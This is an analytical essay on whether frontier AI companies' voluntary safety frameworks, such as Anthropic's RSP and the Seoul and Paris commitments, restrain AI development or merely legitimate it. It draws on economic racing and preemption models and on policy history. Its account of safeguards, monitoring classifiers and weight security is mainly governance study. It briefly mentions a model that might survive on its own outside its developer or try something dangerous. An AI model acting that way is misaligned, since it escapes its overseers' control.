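# Do voluntary safety commitments restrain frontier AI development or license it?

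## What the commitments are and how to tell restraint from legitimation

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made public promises about safety. They have published policies on how they will test their models for dangerous abilities, signed pledges at international summits and at the White House, and let government scientists test models before release. The companies wrote most of the terms themselves, and when the practice began no law required them to write any. Some people think these promises restrain a risky technology. Others think they mainly help the companies keep building, because governments, staff and the public feel that someone is managing the risks. A single promise can do both, which is a large part of why the argument has lasted.

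Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, though people also use the phrase for the companies that train them. A model is no longer at the frontier once better ones arrive. Companies reach the next frontier largely by scaling, which means using more computing power, data and training to make a model more capable. Scaling is hard to govern because the risks emerge after the rules have been written. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote its first safety policy in September 2023, language models did little beyond chat. By the time Anthropic (2026) explained the policy's third version, they could browse the web, run code and operate computers.

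### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and manage severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its own a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP); OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework. Most frameworks have the same skeleton. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve of them by a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists capability thresholds, protection of the model's weights against theft, limits on what users can get the model to do, and conditions for halting a release. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards.)

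The if-then commitment holds the parts together. It is a promise that if a model reaches a capability threshold (a stated level of dangerous ability), named safeguards will be in place or work will stop. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), Holden Karnofsky, who set out the general form, argued that it lets people prepare for a catastrophe without first agreeing on whether one is near.

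Biological weapons are the best-documented case. Anthropic set its threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model above that threshold needed the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which are meant to prevent both misuse by users and theft of the model's weights. Until May 2025, Anthropic had released every model under the lighter ASL-2.

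Everything then depends on the meaning of "significantly", which Anthropic tried to settle by experiment. It gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a page from an advocacy group's comparison of seven AI companies, each group had eight to ten people, the consultancy Deloitte oversaw the grading, and none of the other six companies had a trial of this kind to show. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants with Claude Opus 4, the model it was about to release, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. But a better plan does not show that someone could carry it out in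 a laboratory. When Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic procedures, it saw no benefit from model access.

The tests did not show whether Opus 4 had passed the capability thresholds for ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if it was far enough below those thresholds for ASL-2 safeguards to suffice, or if it had passed them and Anthropic had put ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing stronger. Anthropic could no longer show that Opus 4 was far enough below the thresholds, so it chose to treat the model as if it had passed them and released it in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections.

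These protections burdened Anthropic and its users. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes classifiers, smaller models that watch conversations in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. They add "moderate" computing costs and sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic also counted more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It reserved the right to relax the protections if later tests showed the model had not reached the threshold. The protections have instead become routine. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 could help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and applied the same ASL-3 protections that its predecessor had.

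In the example, the model is made safer and then sold, and Anthropic designed the framework to produce both results. The deployment rule is a conditional permission ("we may deploy"). Whether this counts as restraint or a licence depends on how demanding the conditions are and what Anthropic would have done without them.

### Testing institutes, summits and the Seoul promise

Several governments have set up public institutes that test frontier models in addition to the companies' own testing. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They have knowledge that companies lack, especially about what hostile states and terrorist groups are trying to do. Anthropic has described its work with both as voluntary. One of its system cards, the technical reports published with its models, has a section on testing by the UK institute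 and another on attempts with CAISI to draw out dangerous biological knowledge. Inviting an institute to test a model can uncover problems, but it also lets the company tell others that a government has tested its model.

International summits have served as the occasions and deadlines for these commitments. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea and Britain held the second in Seoul in May 2024, and France hosted the third in February 2025. Governments make promises to each other at these meetings, and companies sign separate texts. At Seoul, for example, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

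The most important company text is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of eight commitments that sixteen companies accepted at Seoul. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the text. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit, assess risks across a model's life, set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and explain what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

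Taken alone, that is a promise to stop, and it covers development as well as release. But the surrounding text gives the companies considerable discretion. They choose the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Their approaches "may evolve" if they explain the changes publicly, and they may withhold commercially sensitive information if the harm from disclosing it would outweigh the benefit to society. They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks. The signatories also promised to continue development, since the good practices they affirmed include developing and deploying frontier AI to help solve the world's greatest problems.

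### A short chronology

- July 2023: Seven American companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, make voluntary commitments at the White House, including security testing before release.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first RSP, which it developed with METR.
- November 2023: The Bletchley summit takes place. For it, the British government had drawn up a list of good practices, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which asks companies to set thresholds in advance and be ready to pause if safeguards are missing.
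- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments. Others join later, for a total of twenty.
- Early 2025: Frameworks spread. An earlier edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had found only three developers with detailed ones; in March METR (2025) added nine more. The total still stood at twelve in December, by the count that Zhang and colleagues give.
- February 2026: Anthropic rewrites its RSP and drops its commitment to pause development when safeguards are inadequate.
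- September 2026: The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission call for mandatory testing of frontier models, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Eight days after the call appeared, six American companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe.
- November 2026: Governments and companies sign the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies; the list in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a day later, has nine of each. The developers promise, among other things, to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training.

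Most of the frameworks appeared in early 2025, around the deadline the companies had accepted at Seoul, and then the number stopped growing. The pledge probably did lead companies to write them. It is harder to tell whether it changed how anyone trains or releases a model.

### Constraint and legitimation

A commitment restrains a company when it makes the company act more safely than it otherwise would, at some disadvantage to itself. It legitimates AI development when it makes continuing that work more acceptable to other people, whether or not the company's conduct changes. Both definitions concern effects rather than motives, so even a sincere promise can legitimate development, and a company can be restrained by a promise it made cynically. Legitimation is not bad in itself, since people have good reason to feel reassured by safeguards that work. It becomes a problem when people feel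 more reassured than the safeguards justify.

The ASL-3 decision looks like a case of both restraint and legitimation. Anthropic took on the burden of classifiers and security controls, which also gave it a public justification for selling a model that it could not show was below the ASL-3 threshold.

The Seoul signatories that never produced a framework, eight of the twenty according to Zhang and colleagues, are an example of legitimation without constraint. When the commitments were announced, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said they would ensure "transparency and accountability", as quoted in The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, a highly cited AI researcher and prominent voice on AI risk, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. Some of the eight joined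 only later, but Zhipu signed at the start, shared in that praise and never published the promised framework. Scholars of organisations call a gap between formal policy and actual conduct decoupling. Critics use the term safetywashing when a company presents work or policies as improving safety although they do little for it.

Constraint without legitimation is rarer, because a company that has paid for a safeguard has every reason to advertise it. The closest example may be a part of Anthropic's ASL-3 package that limits how fast data can leave the systems holding Claude's weights. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out at the limited rate. Imposing the limit forced Anthropic to work out how data moved through its own systems, but probably few voters or legislators think better of AI development because of it.

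Some terms neither restrain development nor legitimate it. The first RSP included a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin intended to allow for a sixfold increase in scale before a model reached a dangerous level. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of the policy's revisions that in one area of testing it never designed its evaluations to establish this margin, because its methods could not make such predictions with confidence. In that area the buffer did little to restrain the company, and it was too obscure to have reassured many outsiders.

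### Five tests

Real commitments are hard to sort into these categories because nobody can observe the same company training the same model without having made any commitments. Comparing companies with and without frameworks is a poor substitute, since early adopters may already have cared more about the risks or had more to fear from regulators. Comparing the years before and after 2023 is not much better, because models became far more capable and governments more attentive over the same period. Five tests make the problem more tractable, though none eliminates it.

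The most direct test is whether a commitment changed a costly decision. A delayed release or an abandoned training run is better evidence of constraint than any number of published documents. Anthropic said in 2026 that its RSP had spurred it to develop stronger safeguards at a reasonable cost. Anthropic is best placed to know, but it also has an interest in the answer. It might have built such safeguards without the RSP, since a company that fears lawsuits and bad publicity would want to keep weapons advice out of its product anyway. The same doubt applies to the September 2026 accord. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures in some form. The record can also understate restraint, because a company may quietly shelve a dangerous project and outsiders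 will never hear of it.

It also matters whether anyone outside the company can enforce the commitment. The Seoul text provides for no penalties and no inspector. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to one million dollars, so part of what began as a promise is now a legal duty there. Good behaviour is then hard to credit to the promise, because companies may be complying to avoid a fine. We also learn little if no fines are imposed, since that could mean that the threat worked, that the company never intended to break the commitment, or that nobody was checking.

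Another test is durability, meaning whether the terms survive once they become hard to keep. This test can't yet be applied to terms that have never been hard to keep. Some commitments contain an escape clause, which lets the company relax them in stated circumstances, such as when competitors do not match them. A company can also rewrite the policy. Anthropic has issued eight versions of its RSP in under three years. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, after missing a deadline by three days, on the grounds that rushed tests were worse. It had also promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, it had published no such definition, and a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Revisions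 like these may reflect honest learning, because the science of testing models did change. To distinguish learning from retreat, one would have to know whether the company would have made the same edit if the old term had been easy to keep.

A commitment can also make binding law more or less likely. Zhang and colleagues credit the voluntary frameworks with informing rules in the European Union, California and New York, which suggests that the commitments act as a constraint. But companies can also head off a stricter law by adopting a weaker voluntary measure, which is called preemption by self-regulation. (This differs from federal preemption, in which US federal law overrides state law.) When a legislature copies the industry's template, the template may have made a law possible where there would have been none, or it may have displaced a tougher one. Telling which happened requires guessing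 what the legislature would have done without the template.

Last, a commitment directs money, because a company that has tied its releases to a threshold has to pay for tests of that threshold and for the safeguards behind it. By Anthropic's count in July 2025, every published framework from a frontier company mentioned biological risk, and Anthropic was by then funding a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. That spending may well have reduced a real danger, but it is much less clear whether the money would otherwise have gone to research on different risks, to more scaling, or to something unrelated to safety. Spending on work that could reveal a reason to stop is better evidence of constraint than spending on work that mainly helps clear the next model for release, but a single bioweapons trial can serve either purpose, depending on what the company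 does with the result.

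## Theories of how a voluntary commitment can restrain or license scaling

Anthropic's first RSP started a continuing argument. In autumn 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, some people who had worked on the idea defended it publicly, while critics attacked it as weak or misleading. Both sides relied on premises about politics and competition that nobody could test at the time. Economists and sociologists had already studied similar promises in other settings, and in 2026 economists began to model AI companies directly. This research makes it easier to see which of the 2023 premises matter.

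### The 2023 dispute

The main defenders all had some connection with the project. Anthropic had consulted Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about its tests. Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic, had helped draft the policy. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had spent months helping to get such policies adopted. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Among the critics, Simeon Campos had worked on AI standards in European and international bodies, and Jack Stilgoe is a scholar of science policy.

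The defenders did not think promises alone would be enough. Christiano wrote that voluntary commitments were no substitute for regulation, and that in an ideal world the safest course would probably be to pause immediately. Karnofsky would also have had the whole world pause if it were up to him. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if companies built very advanced systems soon and on the current path. But neither expected a global pause, and Karnofsky thought a conditional one could win broader support. So the disagreement was about whether an insufficient promise is a step towards adequate restraint or takes its place.

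A framework restrains a developer only if its tests catch a dangerous model in time. Christiano put the chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%, and thought very good policies, implemented well, might cut the risk tenfold. Campos objected that the thresholds described abilities rather than risks. In established risk management, a company sets a maximum acceptable likelihood for a harm of a given size, then estimates the actual likelihood and adds safeguards until the estimate is within the limit. American nuclear regulators, for example, require reactor designs to have a theoretical rate of core damage no higher than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic wrote in its policy that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own outside the company, and Campos pointed out that this might mean one chance in ten or one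 in a thousand. When Campos informally asked forecasters and safety researchers about models at that level, some put the annual chance of human extinction above 1%, and as high as 5%.

The defenders conceded some points. Christiano called the first tests rough and preliminary, and accepted that people could reasonably object to calling a 1% risk of extinction "responsible". Hubinger argued that, with enough effort, researchers can find out whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, but that nobody yet knew how to test whether a much more capable model *would* try. He therefore wanted frameworks to leave an explicit gap for the second kind of test, and to block further scaling at that point until research had filled it.

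Campos was right that without a stated risk tolerance, nobody can say how much danger remains in a model that passes its tests. But a numerical tolerance would have restrained Anthropic only if outsiders could check it, and a range like Karnofsky's suggests they would have had little agreed evidence to use. Campos's best reply is that nuclear engineers in the 1970s also had little data, and their estimates improved because they had to keep making them.

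Hubinger also claimed that frameworks were "pauses done right". Anyone who wants a pause, he argued, presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask companies and governments to adopt that condition. Companies find this easier to accept than an immediate halt because they risk only possible future profits. A defender of the open letter that called for a six-month pause earlier in 2023 replied that this assumes the pause will end, when there may be no adequate safeguards for the next generation of models. And a company that decides for itself when to resume is under the same competitive pressure that made it scale before.

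Other readers had trouble finding the point at which Anthropic would have to stop. The conditions for continuing to scale were mostly security measures, which the company could carry out whenever it liked, and no test result would by itself halt the work. Hubinger conceded that this made for a relatively weak commitment to pause. He replied that the order still mattered, since Anthropic had to finish the measures before it had an ASL-3 model, and that the company had promised to write stricter conditions for the next level, ASL-4, by then. The strength of the commitment therefore depended mostly on the ASL-4 definition, which did not appear in time.

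Jack Stilgoe, in *Figuring on Biggering*, had a more basic doubt about whether developers would assess their own products honestly. He agreed with Rachel Coldicutt of Careful Industries that the people building AI may be the worst placed to judge its risks, because all their incentives are to put off looking. He mentioned asbestos, which was banned about a century after the first warnings. He also thought that laboratory tests would miss the risks that come from scale itself. Facebook poses different problems with billions of users than it did in a Harvard dormitory, even if the software is much the same. Unlike Campos, Stilgoe regarded the catastrophic risks as imaginary and a distraction from surveillance, labour rights and misinformation.

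The defenders answered the charge of dishonesty by calling for outside scrutiny. Christiano wanted independent oversight of changes to the policies, and Hubinger wanted external auditors to make sure companies did not run weak tests. Both measures would help if a company were cheating on its chosen tests. They would do much less about Stilgoe's other complaint, since an auditor who checks a bioweapons test against a company's own threshold has no reason to examine the effects of a billion people using the model.

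The argument depended most on whether frameworks would help or hinder regulation. Christiano thought they would make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have significant reservations if he believed the opposite. Legislators can learn from frameworks what companies already do, and critics have a specific text to criticize. Hubinger added that governments are good at dealing with an industry in which most companies accept a standard and a few refuse. Campos expected officials to be misled, because they would struggle to judge the details that separate a strong framework from a weak one, and the weak one would appeal to them by seeming to offer safety without slowing progress. Another critic worried that the British government, which wanted something to show its voters, might settle for whatever the companies offered. One supporter replied that this would matter only if there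 were a single chance to legislate, and expected AI's growing economic importance to create many.

Karnofsky argued that the danger was modest with or without political support for strict rules. If there were strong support for rules that went beyond what companies wanted, politicians would treat the industry's standard as a minimum. If there were no such support, a standard that included conditional pauses would be a major improvement on nothing. This argument assumes that companies' actions don't affect political support. But a framework might reduce the demand for a law, which could move a country from strong support to none.

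### How a pledge can head off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how polluting firms can avoid regulation by restraining themselves. Consumers can campaign for regulation, but doing so is costly, so a firm can restrain itself just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile. The tactic resembles an established firm's overinvestment to make market entry unprofitable for newcomers, except that the polluter deters its opponents by making them better off.

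Self-regulation that preempts a law can benefit society. Consumers can still campaign for the law after the firm has cut its pollution, and they start from a better position than before. If they choose not to, it is presumably because the law would not improve on the voluntary cut by enough to justify the expense of campaigning. The firm also gains, since it would not have acted otherwise, and both sides save the expense of a political fight.

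The argument holds only if consumers can tell what the firm has done, which is hard when the product is a lower chance of catastrophe. The restraint must also last, but a company can rewrite its framework once legislators have moved on to other issues, whereas repealing a law takes another political fight. Foreigners and future generations are also at risk, but they have no vote, so their interests do not affect how much restraint the firm has to offer to avert a campaign.

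Maxwell and colleagues found evidence for the mechanism in data on toxic chemicals. Firms reduced their releases when the threat of regulation grew, which the researchers measured by membership in conservation groups. If voluntary restraint usually works this way, much of its effect comes from the threat of regulation, so a pledge that permanently removes the threat also removes one of the firm's main reasons for keeping the pledge.

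In an invented example with arbitrary units, a proposed law has an even chance of passing and would cost a firm 10 and yield 10 units of safety. The firm can make a pledge that costs 2 and yields 3 units of safety. If the law passes as well, the firm pays for both, but total safety is still 10. Whether the pledge saves the firm money or improves safety on average depends on how it changes the law's chances.

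| | Chance of the law | Firm's expected cost | Expected safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pledge makes the law less likely | 0.2 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Pledge makes the law more likely | 0.6 | 8 | 7.2 |

In the middle row, the firm pays 2 for the pledge and has a 0.2 chance of paying another 10, so its expected cost is 4. Expected safety is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4. The firm keeps its pledge, yet people are less safe on average than if it had promised nothing. In the last row, people are much safer, but the firm pays 8 instead of 5, so a firm that only wanted to minimise its costs would not make that pledge.

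With these numbers, a pledge both saves the firm money and raises expected safety only if it leaves the law's chance of passing between about 0.29 and 0.3. A stronger pledge that yielded 5 units of safety for the same cost would not lower expected safety even if it eliminated the law's chance of passing. The content of a framework therefore matters a great deal even to someone who cares only about legislation.

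An outcome with less safety can still be better overall, because the law in the example is expensive. If a unit of safety is worth one unit of cost, the law has no net benefit, and society comes out slightly ahead (by 0.4) when the pledge displaces it. Society comes out behind once a unit of safety is worth more than about 1.7 units of cost. People who think AI might kill everyone will value safety far above that threshold, while people who find this far-fetched may value it below. Some disputes that seem to be about corporate honesty are probably about how much safety is worth.

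A firm might make the pledge in the last row because it cares about safety for its own sake, expects the law to hurt its rivals more, or misjudged the politics and hoped to end up in the middle row. A pledge that brings a law closer is therefore only weak evidence of good intentions. The example also treats the law as fixed, but legislators can copy a framework into statute, as some later did. How much real pledges change the demand for regulation is an empirical question, and *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* found in experiments that fairly modest pledges can reduce it.

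### How policy and practice come apart

In the preemption model, a firm plans ahead and keeps its promises. But a promise can also change nothing, even if nobody intended that. Meyer and Rowan (1977) explain how this happens in *Institutionalized Organizations*, with many examples from schools and hospitals.

Modern societies have firm ideas about which departments, qualified professionals and written procedures a proper organisation should have. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas myths, since organisations have to adopt them whether or not they improve the work. Organisations that comply gain legitimacy, which makes it easier to raise money and survive. But general rules often fit particular cases badly, and rules from different sources contradict each other. An organisation would disrupt its own work if it enforced every rule strictly, and would lose legitimacy if it admitted to ignoring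 them. So it keeps the formal structure but lets daily work differ from it, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

The signs include vague goals and a failure to collect figures that would show whether the procedures work. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and schools produce students rather than learning. Inspections continue, but as ceremonies. The organisation stays respectable through a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which staff and outsiders assume that everyone is doing their job and tactfully avoid checking. Outsiders therefore take part willingly, and staff can be entirely sincere.

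Decoupling is most likely where outsiders find it hard to judge the output. Customers and governments can inspect a carmaker's cars, but nobody can observe a fall in the chance of catastrophe from, say, 3% to 2%. A year without disaster is consistent with either figure. On this theory, frontier companies should have similar frameworks but behave quite differently. The frameworks do look alike, but they would also look alike if companies had simply converged on good ideas. A company's response to a bad test result is better evidence. If the release goes ahead on schedule and nobody has to explain why, the company's policy is decoupled from its work.

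Meyer and Rowan also discuss organisations that answer criticism by promising reform. They thought this a poor solution, because promising a proper structure later makes the present one look illegitimate. Campos complained that supporters of frameworks made a similar promise, saying that the first versions would be weak but that ambition would rise over time. Such promises are sometimes kept, and they may serve AI companies better than they served Meyer and Rowan's organisations, since few people dispute that the science of testing models is young.

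The same theory allows a more hopeful outcome, in which a commitment adopted for legitimacy comes to constrain the company. Meyer and Rowan note that units inside an organisation gain power when they do well by ceremonial standards, even if their contribution to output is unclear. A company might set up a safety team largely for appearances, then publish a policy requiring that team to report before each release. The team would then have bargaining power, because ignoring it would embarrass the company. This depends on staff who are willing to use their position and on outsiders who would notice if the company overruled them.

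### Why stopping alone may achieve little

Even a company that intends to keep its promise to stop has to consider what its rivals will do. If it stops alone, it bears the whole commercial cost, while everyone shares any gain in safety. That gain may be small, because rivals can build the same dangerous model a few months later. Each company may therefore prefer to continue even though all would be better off if all stopped, which is a collective action problem.

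Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put numbers on the problem with a model of three companies. A catastrophe at any one of them wipes out the future profits of all three. If there is none, the company that gets to very advanced AI first has the best chance of winning a large commercial prize. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, so an extra month of delay can lower the total risk (strictly, the cumulative hazard). The model asks how much risk a month must remove before a company will accept the delay. For N racing companies the answer is

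Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly rate at which companies discount later profits, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The N in the first term is there because each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second term is the pull of the prize. With three companies, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the total is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule nobody can gain a lead and the companies count the whole danger together, so the bar drops to r, or 0.25%. A month of delay that removes 2% of risk is well worth having for the group, yet no racing company would accept it.

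In Gan's calibration, the racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that beats human experts in every domain, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule lengthens this to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the parameter κ to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so these figures are not forecasts. Those choices affect the size of the gap between one company's incentives and the group's, but not whether the gap exists.

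If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less than the safety benefit of a common rule. When the restraint is small, rivals may even speed up if the prize is modest compared with the profits each company would earn anyway. Even under a voluntary agreement on speed, each company gains by speeding up again once everyone has slowed down.

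In Gan's model, safety work can also license scaling without misleading anybody. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept to their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But because speed is now less dangerous, they race faster, and the chance falls only to 66%. Something similar happens when a rule makes every company raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%. The companies respond by putting 75% into capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54%. The September 2026 White House accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that such an accord could lower the risk without slowing the race. In the model, companies get the extra computing power by serving customers less, and lose nothing by it. Real companies need the revenue, so the effect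 may well be smaller in practice.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Stopping alone can make sense for a company if the danger is great enough, because a disaster would also destroy its own profits. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when this holds, using a model of two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. The safety line, set by the current state of safety knowledge, advances at a steady speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the line. Above it, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

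The outcome depends on the level of danger, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single "effective hazard". They compare two outcomes, one in which firms race indefinitely and one in which they keep pace with safety indefinitely. Of these, only the race is stable when the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β). Above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Between the two values, both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other.

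In one of their examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls within it. Both firms would prefer joint restraint. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gets a short period of safety, loses its lead, and ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

Promises that depend on what rivals do are most useful when the danger is moderate. When the danger is low, firms prefer to race whatever anyone promises, and when it is very high, a firm has reason to slow down without waiting for the other. In between, a credible offer to slow down if the rival does too can move both firms from racing to a safe pace. Each firm keeps to that pace as long as the other has, under the threat that any breach will lead to racing forever.

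The threat works only if the rival discovers a breach quickly. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm develops a model and when its rival can see it. In the middle range, and as long as the danger never climbs too high, joint restraint survives short delays but collapses beyond a certain length, because a firm that cheats can build too large a lead before the other reacts. Transparency commitments can therefore help restrain development. A promise to report on unreleased models may make it safer for a rival to stop, even though it does not oblige the company making it to stop anything.

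*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants based their choices on their opponent's earlier ones, which is somewhat encouraging for promises that depend on what rivals do. But participants were also more inclined to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. Similarly, even in the cooperative equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that has fallen behind develops at full speed until it catches up, and the leader has to accept this. The leader would therefore have to give up its lead, and it is the company whose restraint would slow the frontier most.

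Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, and their safety knowledge advances at the same rate whatever they do. In both models, firms care only about their own losses, and restraint would be easier to sustain if they gave some weight to everyone else's. Real companies must also worry about competitors abroad, which is one reason Christiano doubted that a pause confined to the West would reduce risk.

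Some safety frameworks include an escape clause that a company could invoke to get ahead of less careful competitors. Campos called it the "white knight clause" and thought it nullified the commitment, because every company believes it is the responsible one. A company that used the clause would have to justify itself to its board, its employees and the authorities. Campos granted that this provided some accountability but doubted it would deter anyone, since a government that needed a company to come to the rescue would not be paying much attention.

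Campos suggested reversing the promise, so that companies would pledge to follow much stricter rules if every other large developer did too, with reliable enforcement and government permission for anything that might otherwise break competition law. In a model like Fudenberg and Koh's, the two versions are nearly equivalent, because in both the company holds back only if its rivals do. But they make very different impressions on the public. If at least one serious competitor is certain to carry on, a company with the escape clause gives up nothing and still gets credit for promising to stop. Under Campos's version, it would get no such credit until the other companies and the government had agreed. Anthropic later cited the collective action problem when it gave up its commitment to pause.

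## Experiments and the record of self-regulation in other industries

In the preemption model, a firm can avoid a law by restraining itself first, because people then push less hard for the law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz of Stanford, tests whether people behave this way. The best evidence on whether companies then keep their promises comes from chemical plants and nuclear reactors.

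### Do promises reduce the demand for a law?

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. They reached the activists with help from the conservation group Audubon. They told participants about voluntary programmes in which firms limited their own environmental damage, and measured how much participants still wanted stricter government rules. The experiments covered six issues, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

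Relatively modest programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek tough regulation. For AI, the results for activists and officials probably matter more, because those who work on AI follow safety frameworks closely, while few voters have read one. One might also have expected these activists and officials to be the hardest to placate.

The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined, so a firm that wants to avoid a law needs its competitors to make promises too. Governments have helped AI companies do this by bringing them together. The text that sixteen companies accepted at Seoul is much closer to the industry-wide programmes in the experiments than Anthropic's RSP was in September 2023, when no other company had a similar policy.

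The Swiss researchers Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer later reported a similar effect for a different kind of regulation. In a 2021 article, they concluded that voluntary initiatives can ease public pressure to regulate what firms do abroad. The article is listed in *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives*, a summary from the Swiss national research programme NRP 73.

But Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that company announcements can also increase support for a law, though the effect depended on people's political orientation. Their two studies covered politically contested practices that activists press companies to adopt, such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry. They thought an announcement might reduce support by suggesting that business was already dealing with the problem, or increase it by drawing attention to a problem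 that needed a law.

These results may be compatible, because the two teams asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require every company to do what some already did voluntarily, while Malhotra and his colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond the voluntary programme. A promise could plausibly help a law that copies it and hurt a law that goes further. If so, safety frameworks would have made it easier to require companies to publish and follow a framework, as California now does, and harder to impose stricter rules, for example requiring a government licence before a company trains a model. Christiano and Campos disagreed in 2023 about whether frameworks would help or hinder regulation, and both could have been right, but about different laws.

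### The missing experiment on AI

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether AI companies' safety commitments change support for AI regulation, though some have come close.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. So reassurance does affect opinion about regulating AI, but these messages were about the technology's effects, and a company's promise about its own behavior may be less persuasive.

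People also seem to distrust AI companies as a source of safety rules. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June poll of 1,690 adults, 43% thought AI companies propose regulations mainly to serve themselves, 9% thought they do so mainly to protect the public, and a third were unsure. In the same month, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and required review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

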